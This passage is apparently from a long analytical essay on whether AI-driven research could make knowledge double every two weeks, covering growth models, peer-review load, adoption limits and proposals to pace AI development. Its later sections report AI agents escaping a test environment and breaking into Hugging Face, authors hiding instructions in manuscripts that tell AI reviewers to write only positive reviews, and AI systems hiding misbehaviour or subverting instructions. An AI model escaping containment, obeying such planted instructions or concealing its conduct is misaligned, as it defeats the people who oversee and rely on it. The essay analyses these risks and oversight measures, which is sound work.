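| MacAskill and Moorhouse: conservative scenario | Productivity | 1.8 years | 46 times as long |

Even a century of progress in a decade is far slower than a knowledge base that doubles every two weeks. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, doubling productivity every two weeks would require research effort to jump 16,000-fold, then rise roughly ninefold for each doubling. In their most aggressive scenario, research effort grows a hundred-trillion-fold over ten years. If all of that increase were available as soon as it was needed, it would sustain the two-week pace for only about 20 weeks.

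MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the equation is too simple because it treats thinking as the only input to research. They argue that AI could reuse existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the most useful experiments. Their best precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They estimate that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to match what AlphaFold produced in one year.

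AlphaFold shows that computation can sometimes replace a lot of laboratory work. But it learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and it predicts structures instead of measuring them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that experiments also reveal details that AlphaFold does not provide and that matter for drugs.

A footnote in their paper, credited to Trammell, shows how much depends on whether AI researchers can work in parallel. It assumes that each tenfold increase in researchers adds the same amount to the rate of progress, instead of multiplying it. Ten million times as much effort then raises productivity growth only to about 20% a year, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They accept that their case is no longer clear under this assumption. A two-week doubling would be impossible, because research effort would have to grow by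 a factor with nearly 700 digits.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that total progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine. This is true if progress is measured by simply counting findings. Suppose that mathematics makes up 1% of all recorded findings and doubles every two weeks while every other field stands still. After 14 weeks, mathematics would make up more than half of all findings, and the total would soon come close to doubling every two weeks, even though nobody had learned anything new about cancer.

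### When one slow task holds back the rest

The AI researcher François Chollet (2017) argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that what a mind can achieve depends not only on its brain but also on its body, its surroundings, and the tools and knowledge its civilisation has built up. A very gifted child who grew up without language or other people would not become a great scientist. If the environment limits what a mind can do, a better brain soon reaches that limit.

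Chollet adds that science is already a self-improving system, because it produces better tools for doing science. He thinks it has made roughly linear progress while its resources have grown exponentially. That comparison depends on how one measures progress, and it mostly restates the evidence that ideas get harder to find. It also doesn't show what would happen if AI made research effort grow much faster than it ever has.

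His point about the environment is more relevant here, although the environment limits AI less than it limits an isolated child, because AI systems start with much of what civilisation has written down and can run instruments. But instruments and experiments supply new information at a limited rate, and a system that has drawn every possible conclusion from the available data has to wait for more.

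Economists call a similar idea "weak links". Tasks are weak links when doing one well can't easily make up for doing another badly, which means the elasticity of substitution σ between them is below 1. Amdahl's law is one case of this. The formula that combines labour and computing power becomes Amdahl's law when σ is 0.5 and each task's weight is its original share of the time.

Jones and Tonetti, economists who study how automation has affected growth since 1950, use weak links to project the effects of AI. Economic growth accelerates slowly in their model. Output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. A knowledge base that doubled every two weeks would grow by 19% in three and a half days.

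Jones and Tonetti describe the projection as very preliminary, largely because they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated. Their historical result is more reliable and gives more support to those who expect much faster growth. If the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as they did. Most growth came from giving machines new tasks, so AI that could take over new tasks very quickly could speed up growth a great deal.

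In Davidson and colleagues' model of feedback between sectors, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement over bottlenecks is therefore largely about how long the last tasks, many of them physical, would take to automate.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how large that delay could be. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as picking up a cup, are hard for computers. In the paper's numerical example, automating physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as automating mental work. If computing power grows by about 20% a year, AI can do all the mental work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92.

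The gap depends heavily on the growth rate. If world AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate of about 3.3 times a year, the same two thresholds come after about 2 and 15 years. That gap is much shorter, but it would still allow nearly 350 two-week doublings. The factor of ten million is also an assumption, and others expect physical work to be far easier to automate.

### Factories that make their own workers

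If research needs more laboratories, instruments and power stations, the pace of discovery depends on how fast an economy can build them. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The supply of workers is the slow step. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, he thinks the economy could plausibly double every month or so.

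His formal model gives a much slower rate. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derives the following growth rate for the economy:

(*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology, *h* is the growth rate of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much production depends on human labour, ordinary capital and computers, respectively.

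Hanson uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for these weights and assumes computer prices halve every two years. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. If machines take over all human jobs, the weight of human labour moves to computers, and γ becomes 0.27. The top of the fraction rises about fivefold because falling computer prices now matter much more, and the bottom falls by about half because the economy can manufacture its workers. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the doubling time falls to 18 months. If people keep a fifth of labour's former weight, perhaps because customers prefer human service, the doubling time is 27 months.

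Hanson presents these values as conservative, and raising the three weights by 20% cuts the doubling time to less than six months. However, the model assumes that new capital can be used immediately and never wears out. Buildings and power stations take time to construct, so the calculated doubling time could be too short.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots could do all human work but nobody invented anything new. Binder uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He estimates that the economy could double roughly every year if it reinvested everything, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If it consumed half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

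Electricity generation would be harder to expand than the supply of robots because it needs so much equipment. Starting from today's economy, it would take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. Robots would not be the main constraint, since Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

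A later part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that producers can choose the best existing or historical methods for an economy with very cheap labour. For example, they would no longer need offices and could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Under this assumption, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Suppose that capital produces *c* times its own value each year, that producers reinvest all of it, and that new capital takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

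*g* = *c* · *e*<sup>−*g*τ</sup>

For capital to double every two weeks with no construction delay, it would have to produce its own value in about 20 days. A two-week delay would shorten that to about 10 days, and a six-month delay, which Binder first assumed for buildings, would shorten it to three and a half minutes. Very productive machines can't compensate for slow construction, so a two-week doubling would need a completely different way of building.

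One reader's comment on the series suggests that an economy of machines a fifth of the usual size might double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. The reader acknowledges that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

MacAskill and Moorhouse look to biology for the upper limit. Under ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, and duckweed, a floating plant, can do so in less than two days. Duckweed builds itself from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, so physics allows very fast self-copying. But duckweed doesn't have to build microscopes or chip factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim with confidence that industry could match it. Their examples for the early stage are much slower.

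| Estimate | Doubling time | Compared with two weeks | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson on factories | About 1 month | Twice as long | Human workers, until machines replace them |
| Hanson's growth model | 18 months | 39 times as long | Improvements in computers and other technology |
| Binder, 2017 production methods | About 1 year | 26 times as long | Sectors that need a lot of equipment, such as electricity |
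| Binder, best existing methods | 4–8 months | 9–17 times as long | Construction |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, early stage | 6 months to 2.5 years | 13–65 times as long | Building factories and power stations |

Most of these estimates assume that machines can already do all the work, and Trammell and Korinek agree in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that full automation of production would greatly raise growth. How likely full automation is remains a separate question. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair because Binder's tables describe what industries need from one another, not whether AI could learn to do every job in them.

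More equipment would help science mainly by allowing more experiments at once. If the number of laboratories doubled every six months and each kept working at the same rate, the number of experimental results would also double every six months. The scenario requires a doubling every two weeks, which is 13 times as fast.

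## Checking, absorbing and governing knowledge at this speed

More laboratories would produce more results, but an unchecked result is only a claim. Researchers in most fields rely on peer review, in which a journal's editor asks a few experts to read a manuscript and judge whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This exposes claims and methods to informed criticism before other people build on them, but, as the journal editor Moreno (2026) points out in *Peer Review at Capacity*, it has never guaranteed that a result is correct.

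### The checking load

OpenAlex (2026), an open catalogue of research, lists 477 million works, but 192 million are recent additions from repositories and from DataCite, a registry used mainly for datasets. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024) gives a narrower count of about 80 million articles published between 1980 and 2021. To double even this smaller total in two weeks, researchers or machines would have to write about 5.7 million papers a day.

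Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that reviewers spent over 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. According to the limbic's *medical researchers are giving away billions in labour costs*, the estimate covers 21 million reviews, or about 58,000 a day, and assumes three per published article. At three per paper, the scenario would require 17 million reviews a day, about 300 times as many. The typical reviewer in the survey behind *Scientific sinkhole* wrote six first reviews a year. At that rate, keeping up with the first two weeks' papers would take about a billion reviewers.

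The load would then double every two weeks. Within 20 weeks, it would be too much to handle even if everyone in the world reviewed papers for 40 hours a week.

Journals could make better use of the reviewers they have. Moreno cites a study of biomedicine in which 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. If everyone else reviewed as much as that 20%, the total would rise about 3.5 to 4.7 times. Journals could also pass on the reviewers' reports when they reject a paper, so the next journal doesn't have to start again. These reforms are worthwhile at today's pace, but in the scenario, four weeks of growth would cancel out a fourfold gain in reviewing.

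### What machines can check

Only machines could do most of this checking. Proof checkers such as Lean can check formal proofs, and programmers can use similar tools to prove that a program meets a precise specification. The method fails when the specification is wrong or when the question is about the world rather than logic. A checker can confirm that a conclusion about a drug follows from the recorded measurements, but not that a nurse recorded them correctly.

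AI reviewers can read any kind of paper. Moreno thinks they can help check references, match manuscripts with reviewers and find internal inconsistencies, but he wants a person to remain accountable for every substantive judgement. He notes that AI models may miss unconventional work or invent criticisms.

Conferences have already begun to use AI reviewers. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, where each paper received one AI-written review alongside two from people. Other reviewers use AI without such an arrangement. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, and has not been peer-reviewed. The paper also cites a study by Russo Latona and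 colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Some authors have hidden instructions in their manuscripts that tell AI reviewers to write only positive reviews.

An AI reviewer can also be quite accurate and still let through a lot of bad work. Suppose it accepts 95% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones. If one submission in ten is unsound, fewer than 1% of the accepted papers will be. If cheap writing tools push the unsound share of submissions up to 90%, nearly a third of the accepted papers will be unsound, although the reviewer is as accurate as before. Requiring approval from a second, independent reviewer would reduce that share to about 2%. A second copy of the same model would help much less, because it would make many of the same mistakes.

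Errors would spread faster too. If each fortnight's findings build on the previous fortnight's, and each link has a 1% chance of being wrong, a year-long chain of results has only about a 77% chance of being sound throughout. Scientists today usually have years to notice that a result doesn't hold up before so much depends on it.

### AI-written papers so far

Paper submissions were already growing faster than usual in 2025. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports increases of about 20% at the publisher Elsevier, more than 30% at Springer Nature and 14% at arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review. At 20% a year, submissions double in just under four years, about 100 times the two-week doubling time considered here.

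In data from a major submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers agreed to write at least as many reviews as before, but editors had to send about twice as many invitations to get each acceptance.

AI probably explains part of the growth in submissions. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. It detects AI use by having a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looking for the resulting word patterns in later abstracts. Achim reports the paper's estimate that researchers who adopted AI tools produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on field and circumstances. The method can't measure how much of a paper's research AI did, and researchers who were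 about to write more may have been keener to adopt the tools.

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) finds that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in computer science papers. This agrees with Bornmann and colleagues' explanation for the growth of the whole literature. It is a good reason not to attribute the whole increase to AI, though AI may still account for part of it, because some of the new authors might not have published without its help.

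The evidence on quality is more worrying than the volume. Among manuscripts written without AI, those with more sophisticated prose were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted manuscripts they are less likely to be. Editors can therefore no longer rely on polished writing as a quick sign of careful work. Achim also cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) argues that the rising number of papers leads to poorer oversight and lower quality, although much of the increase it describes came from new open-access publishers, not from AI.

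Research may also be narrowing. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics they studied as a group was about 5% smaller. Most of this work used older kinds of machine learning, which need large datasets and so draw people towards questions for which such datasets already exist. A self-improving research system could also favour certain questions if its developers train it on problems with easily checked answers. Doubling the number of papers on popular questions would then less than double knowledge.

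Achim's own contribution is a mathematical model of how cheaper research can reduce the amount of knowledge that review establishes. In the model, researchers know how good their work is but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how much the paper attempts. The result follows in steps:

1. Ambitious papers are costly to produce, and more so for weaker researchers, so scope helps the editor to tell strong work from weak.
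2. AI makes ambitious-looking papers cheap, so weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones.
3. The editor can demand even broader papers to keep the two apart, but these take longer to review. Eventually no finite amount of reviewing time is enough.
4. More of the reviewers' attention goes to weak work. Reviewers who volunteer because they want to contribute to science see less point in it and offer less time.

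Past a certain point, making research easier to produce therefore stops increasing verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if editors respond in the best possible way. This result is theoretical and assumes that editors cannot observe quality directly. If they can, easier production never does harm in the model. Better checking technology also helps, and submission fees can too. The outcome for the scenario then depends on whether AI improves the checking of research as quickly as the writing of it.

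### When half of all knowledge is two weeks old

At the literature's long-run growth rate, about half of all papers are less than 17 years old. In the scenario, half would be less than two weeks old. A student who knew everything in a field at the start of a 12-week course would know less than 2% of it by the end.

This doesn't mean that 98% of the student's education would be wrong. Newton's laws remain useful however many papers appear, and many new findings would be details that few people need. But nobody could tell from memory which new findings had overturned something important, so doctors and engineers would have to ask an AI system before most consequential decisions. Their expertise would lie more in asking the right question and noticing when an answer makes no sense. It isn't clear how people would acquire this judgement if machines did all the routine work that professionals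 now learn from.

Law and technical standards depend on experts keeping up with new knowledge. In a negligence case, a court typically asks what a competent professional would have done, which is hard to answer if the relevant finding is nine days old and no human has read it. A patent examiner must compare an invention with everything published to decide whether it is new. International technical standards usually take about three years to develop, which is 78 doublings in this scenario.

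Legislation is similarly slow. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who needs a whole day to greet another of his kind. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that time pressure could also push governments towards hasty and overly broad rules. But they also think that rapid progress might spur reform, and that AI forecasting could help institutions prepare.

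Machines would not have most of these difficulties. An AI system could find and use a new result as soon as another system stored it, without any person understanding it. People already depend on a good deal of knowledge without understanding it. Chan and colleagues give the example of programming languages, which let developers write complex software without reading the machine instructions it is translated into. But compilers, the programs that do this translation, have precise specifications and rarely make mistakes, while an AI system's claim about the safety of a chemical is much harder to test.

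The knowledge available to machines could therefore double every two weeks while human understanding grew at about its present rate. Whether people benefited would depend on what the machines did with that knowledge and whether anyone could detect the machines' mistakes.

### Does adoption set the pace?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than progress in AI methods. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around it, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because users and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable.

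Knowledge in use would still double every two weeks if adoption were only delayed. If hospitals adopted every finding exactly one year after its discovery, the number of findings in use would grow as fast as the number discovered, but a year later. Adoption limits this growth if organisations can absorb only a fixed amount of change in a given period. A hospital that can safely change ten procedures a month will change 120 in a year, whether researchers have discovered a thousand better procedures or a billion. Such a limit seems more realistic than a fixed delay, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion for most of the economy.

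This argument is weaker for AI companies, which can act on their own findings. A laboratory that discovers a better training method can use it in its next model without first persuading customers or obtaining a licence. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely out of public view. The self-improvement loop could then progress far beyond what is visible in hospitals or productivity statistics.

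Companies still need money, so the loop eventually depends on wider adoption. thezvi read the documents for Anthropic's share sale and reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, but had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Those reserves could pay for a long period of research before customers caught up with it, but not for all of the computing power, so Anthropic still has to sell products that people find useful.

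### Medicine, safety and power

Faster discovery could bring very large benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if a treatment would prevent 1% of deaths, delaying it by two weeks would lead to over 20,000 more deaths. Cheaper research could also help people with diseases too rare to interest drug companies today.

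In his Hyperdimensional post, Ball expects better chemical design to yield new materials and industrial processes. These improvements add up because manufacturers can use a better battery material in every battery they make. Much of the benefit might also come from existing knowledge. AI systems could re-run old analyses, find errors in published work and connect results from fields whose researchers never read one another's papers.

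But even Amodei's medical forecast needs only a tenfold speed-up, and clinical trials would limit any further gain. Software, including software for breaking into computers, can keep improving without such delays. Speeding up beyond tenfold might therefore add more to the risks than to the benefits.

A system's successor could arrive before anyone has finished testing the system. METR's study of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, which would be five and a half doublings in the scenario. Chan and colleagues call the general problem an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen the gap by producing more code and experiments than people can review, and by leaving staff with less hands-on understanding of the systems they supervise. They could also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed records of their work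 and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident did little economic damage, but it shows that safeguards at a leading company failed even with systems much weaker than those in the scenario. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet, though this time frame is his personal estimate.

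Defenders could use the same speed. Ball points out that attackers could already have exploited the software weaknesses that AI finds, so it is better for defenders to find them first. Every leading AI company also plans to use AI to monitor its agents and to research alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. But defenders depend more than attackers do on other people adopting their work. A company can find a flaw and write a fix within minutes, but its customers may take months to install it.

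Chan and colleagues stress a further difficulty in alignment research, which is measuring whether a system has become safer, especially if it can hide its misbehaviour. Automated research may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, so governments and companies can't assume that the two will advance at the same rate.

A two-week doubling would also turn small leads into large advantages. The table compares this scenario with recent gains in training efficiency, which have been roughly threefold each year.

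| Lead over a rival | Advantage at recent rates | Advantage if efficiency doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4% | 2 times |
| 6 weeks | 14% | 8 times |
| 12 weeks | 29% | 64 times |
| 26 weeks | 73% | about 8,000 times |

A company that is three months ahead today has only a slightly better product, but in this scenario its software would be 64 times as efficient as its rival's. A rival that grew at the same rate would stay three months behind, though it might catch up by stealing the leader's methods or owning more chips. Very few people could also control the leader's software. Chan and colleagues note that a company with far fewer human researchers would have fewer employees who could object to a dangerous decision.

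### Pacing AI research

Amodei's essay, published in September 2026, proposed to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He did not propose to stop training models. In 2023, he had thought that a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

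- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside specialists continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements.
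- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises both commitments but writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. The redactions in METR's study suggest that this conflict will persist, and evaluators may learn a great deal that they cannot tell the public.

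On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, he called for risk assessments, independent testing and audits, mandatory pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14 and said it might extend this later. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said the delay had helped it fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

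A waiting period directly lengthens the generation time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, each round would have to multiply capability about 20- to 86-fold to sustain a two-week doubling, even if all the other work took no time. Any fixed wait would also rule out singular growth under Ord's condition. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be a weak limit, because capability would only have to double each round, and rounds currently take far longer for other reasons.

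How well such a rule worked would depend on its details. During the wait, the laboratory could keep using its previous model for research and improve the scaffolding around it. It could also release many small updates and argue that none was a new model. Regulators would need records of which models did which work. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They suggest that companies could report some of these measures to governments in confidence.

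In a statement quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei says the speed limit is meant to keep humans in the loop of AI development. That is hard to reconcile with thezvi's reading of the company's share documents, in which closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't do so. Both could be true if people kept real control over a process in which AI did nearly all the work. But competition would make that control hard to maintain, because every pause for people to understand the results would give rivals time to catch up.

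Some politicians want much stricter limits. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a new federal department set safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim from the British member of parliament Alex Sobel. Neither American bill has become law, and the Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models.

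A threshold based on computing operations would stop working in this scenario. Under the House bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold once a year. But if training efficiency doubled every two weeks, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would need about 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> a year later, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a few minutes.

Representative Ro Khanna's proposal addresses self-improvement more directly. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes it as a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself and change its objectives without human input. Read literally, the ban would not affect most current practice, because people still direct the research.

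### The case against restricting AI's use in AI research

Amodei rejects a full pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would notice if that stopped being true. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that bound everyone, including China. The answer would separate Amodei's worry about rivals from his other reasons.

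Ball argues against a narrower measure, a ban on using AI to improve AI. He does support laws against handing control of AI companies to AI. But engineers have used AI in AI research for years, and he thinks a ban would slow biomedicine and economic growth and weaken America's position against its rivals. It would also take away tools that companies need to keep AI safe, such as systems that monitor agents for misbehavior. Research into how models work can make them both safer and more capable, so a regulator could not easily allow safety research while banning research that improves capabilities.

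Ball's point about safety tools is hard to answer, and a ban on all AI assistance would be almost impossible to define or enforce. The point is less persuasive against a waiting period, which would let companies use a new model from the first day to monitor agents and find security flaws, and would delay only its use in building a more capable successor. Ball accepts that AI-assisted research could raise the risks considerably within about a year. Like Amodei, he supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents. They still disagree about whether close monitoring is enough to keep people in control of AI research, or whether at some speed people also have to slow it down.
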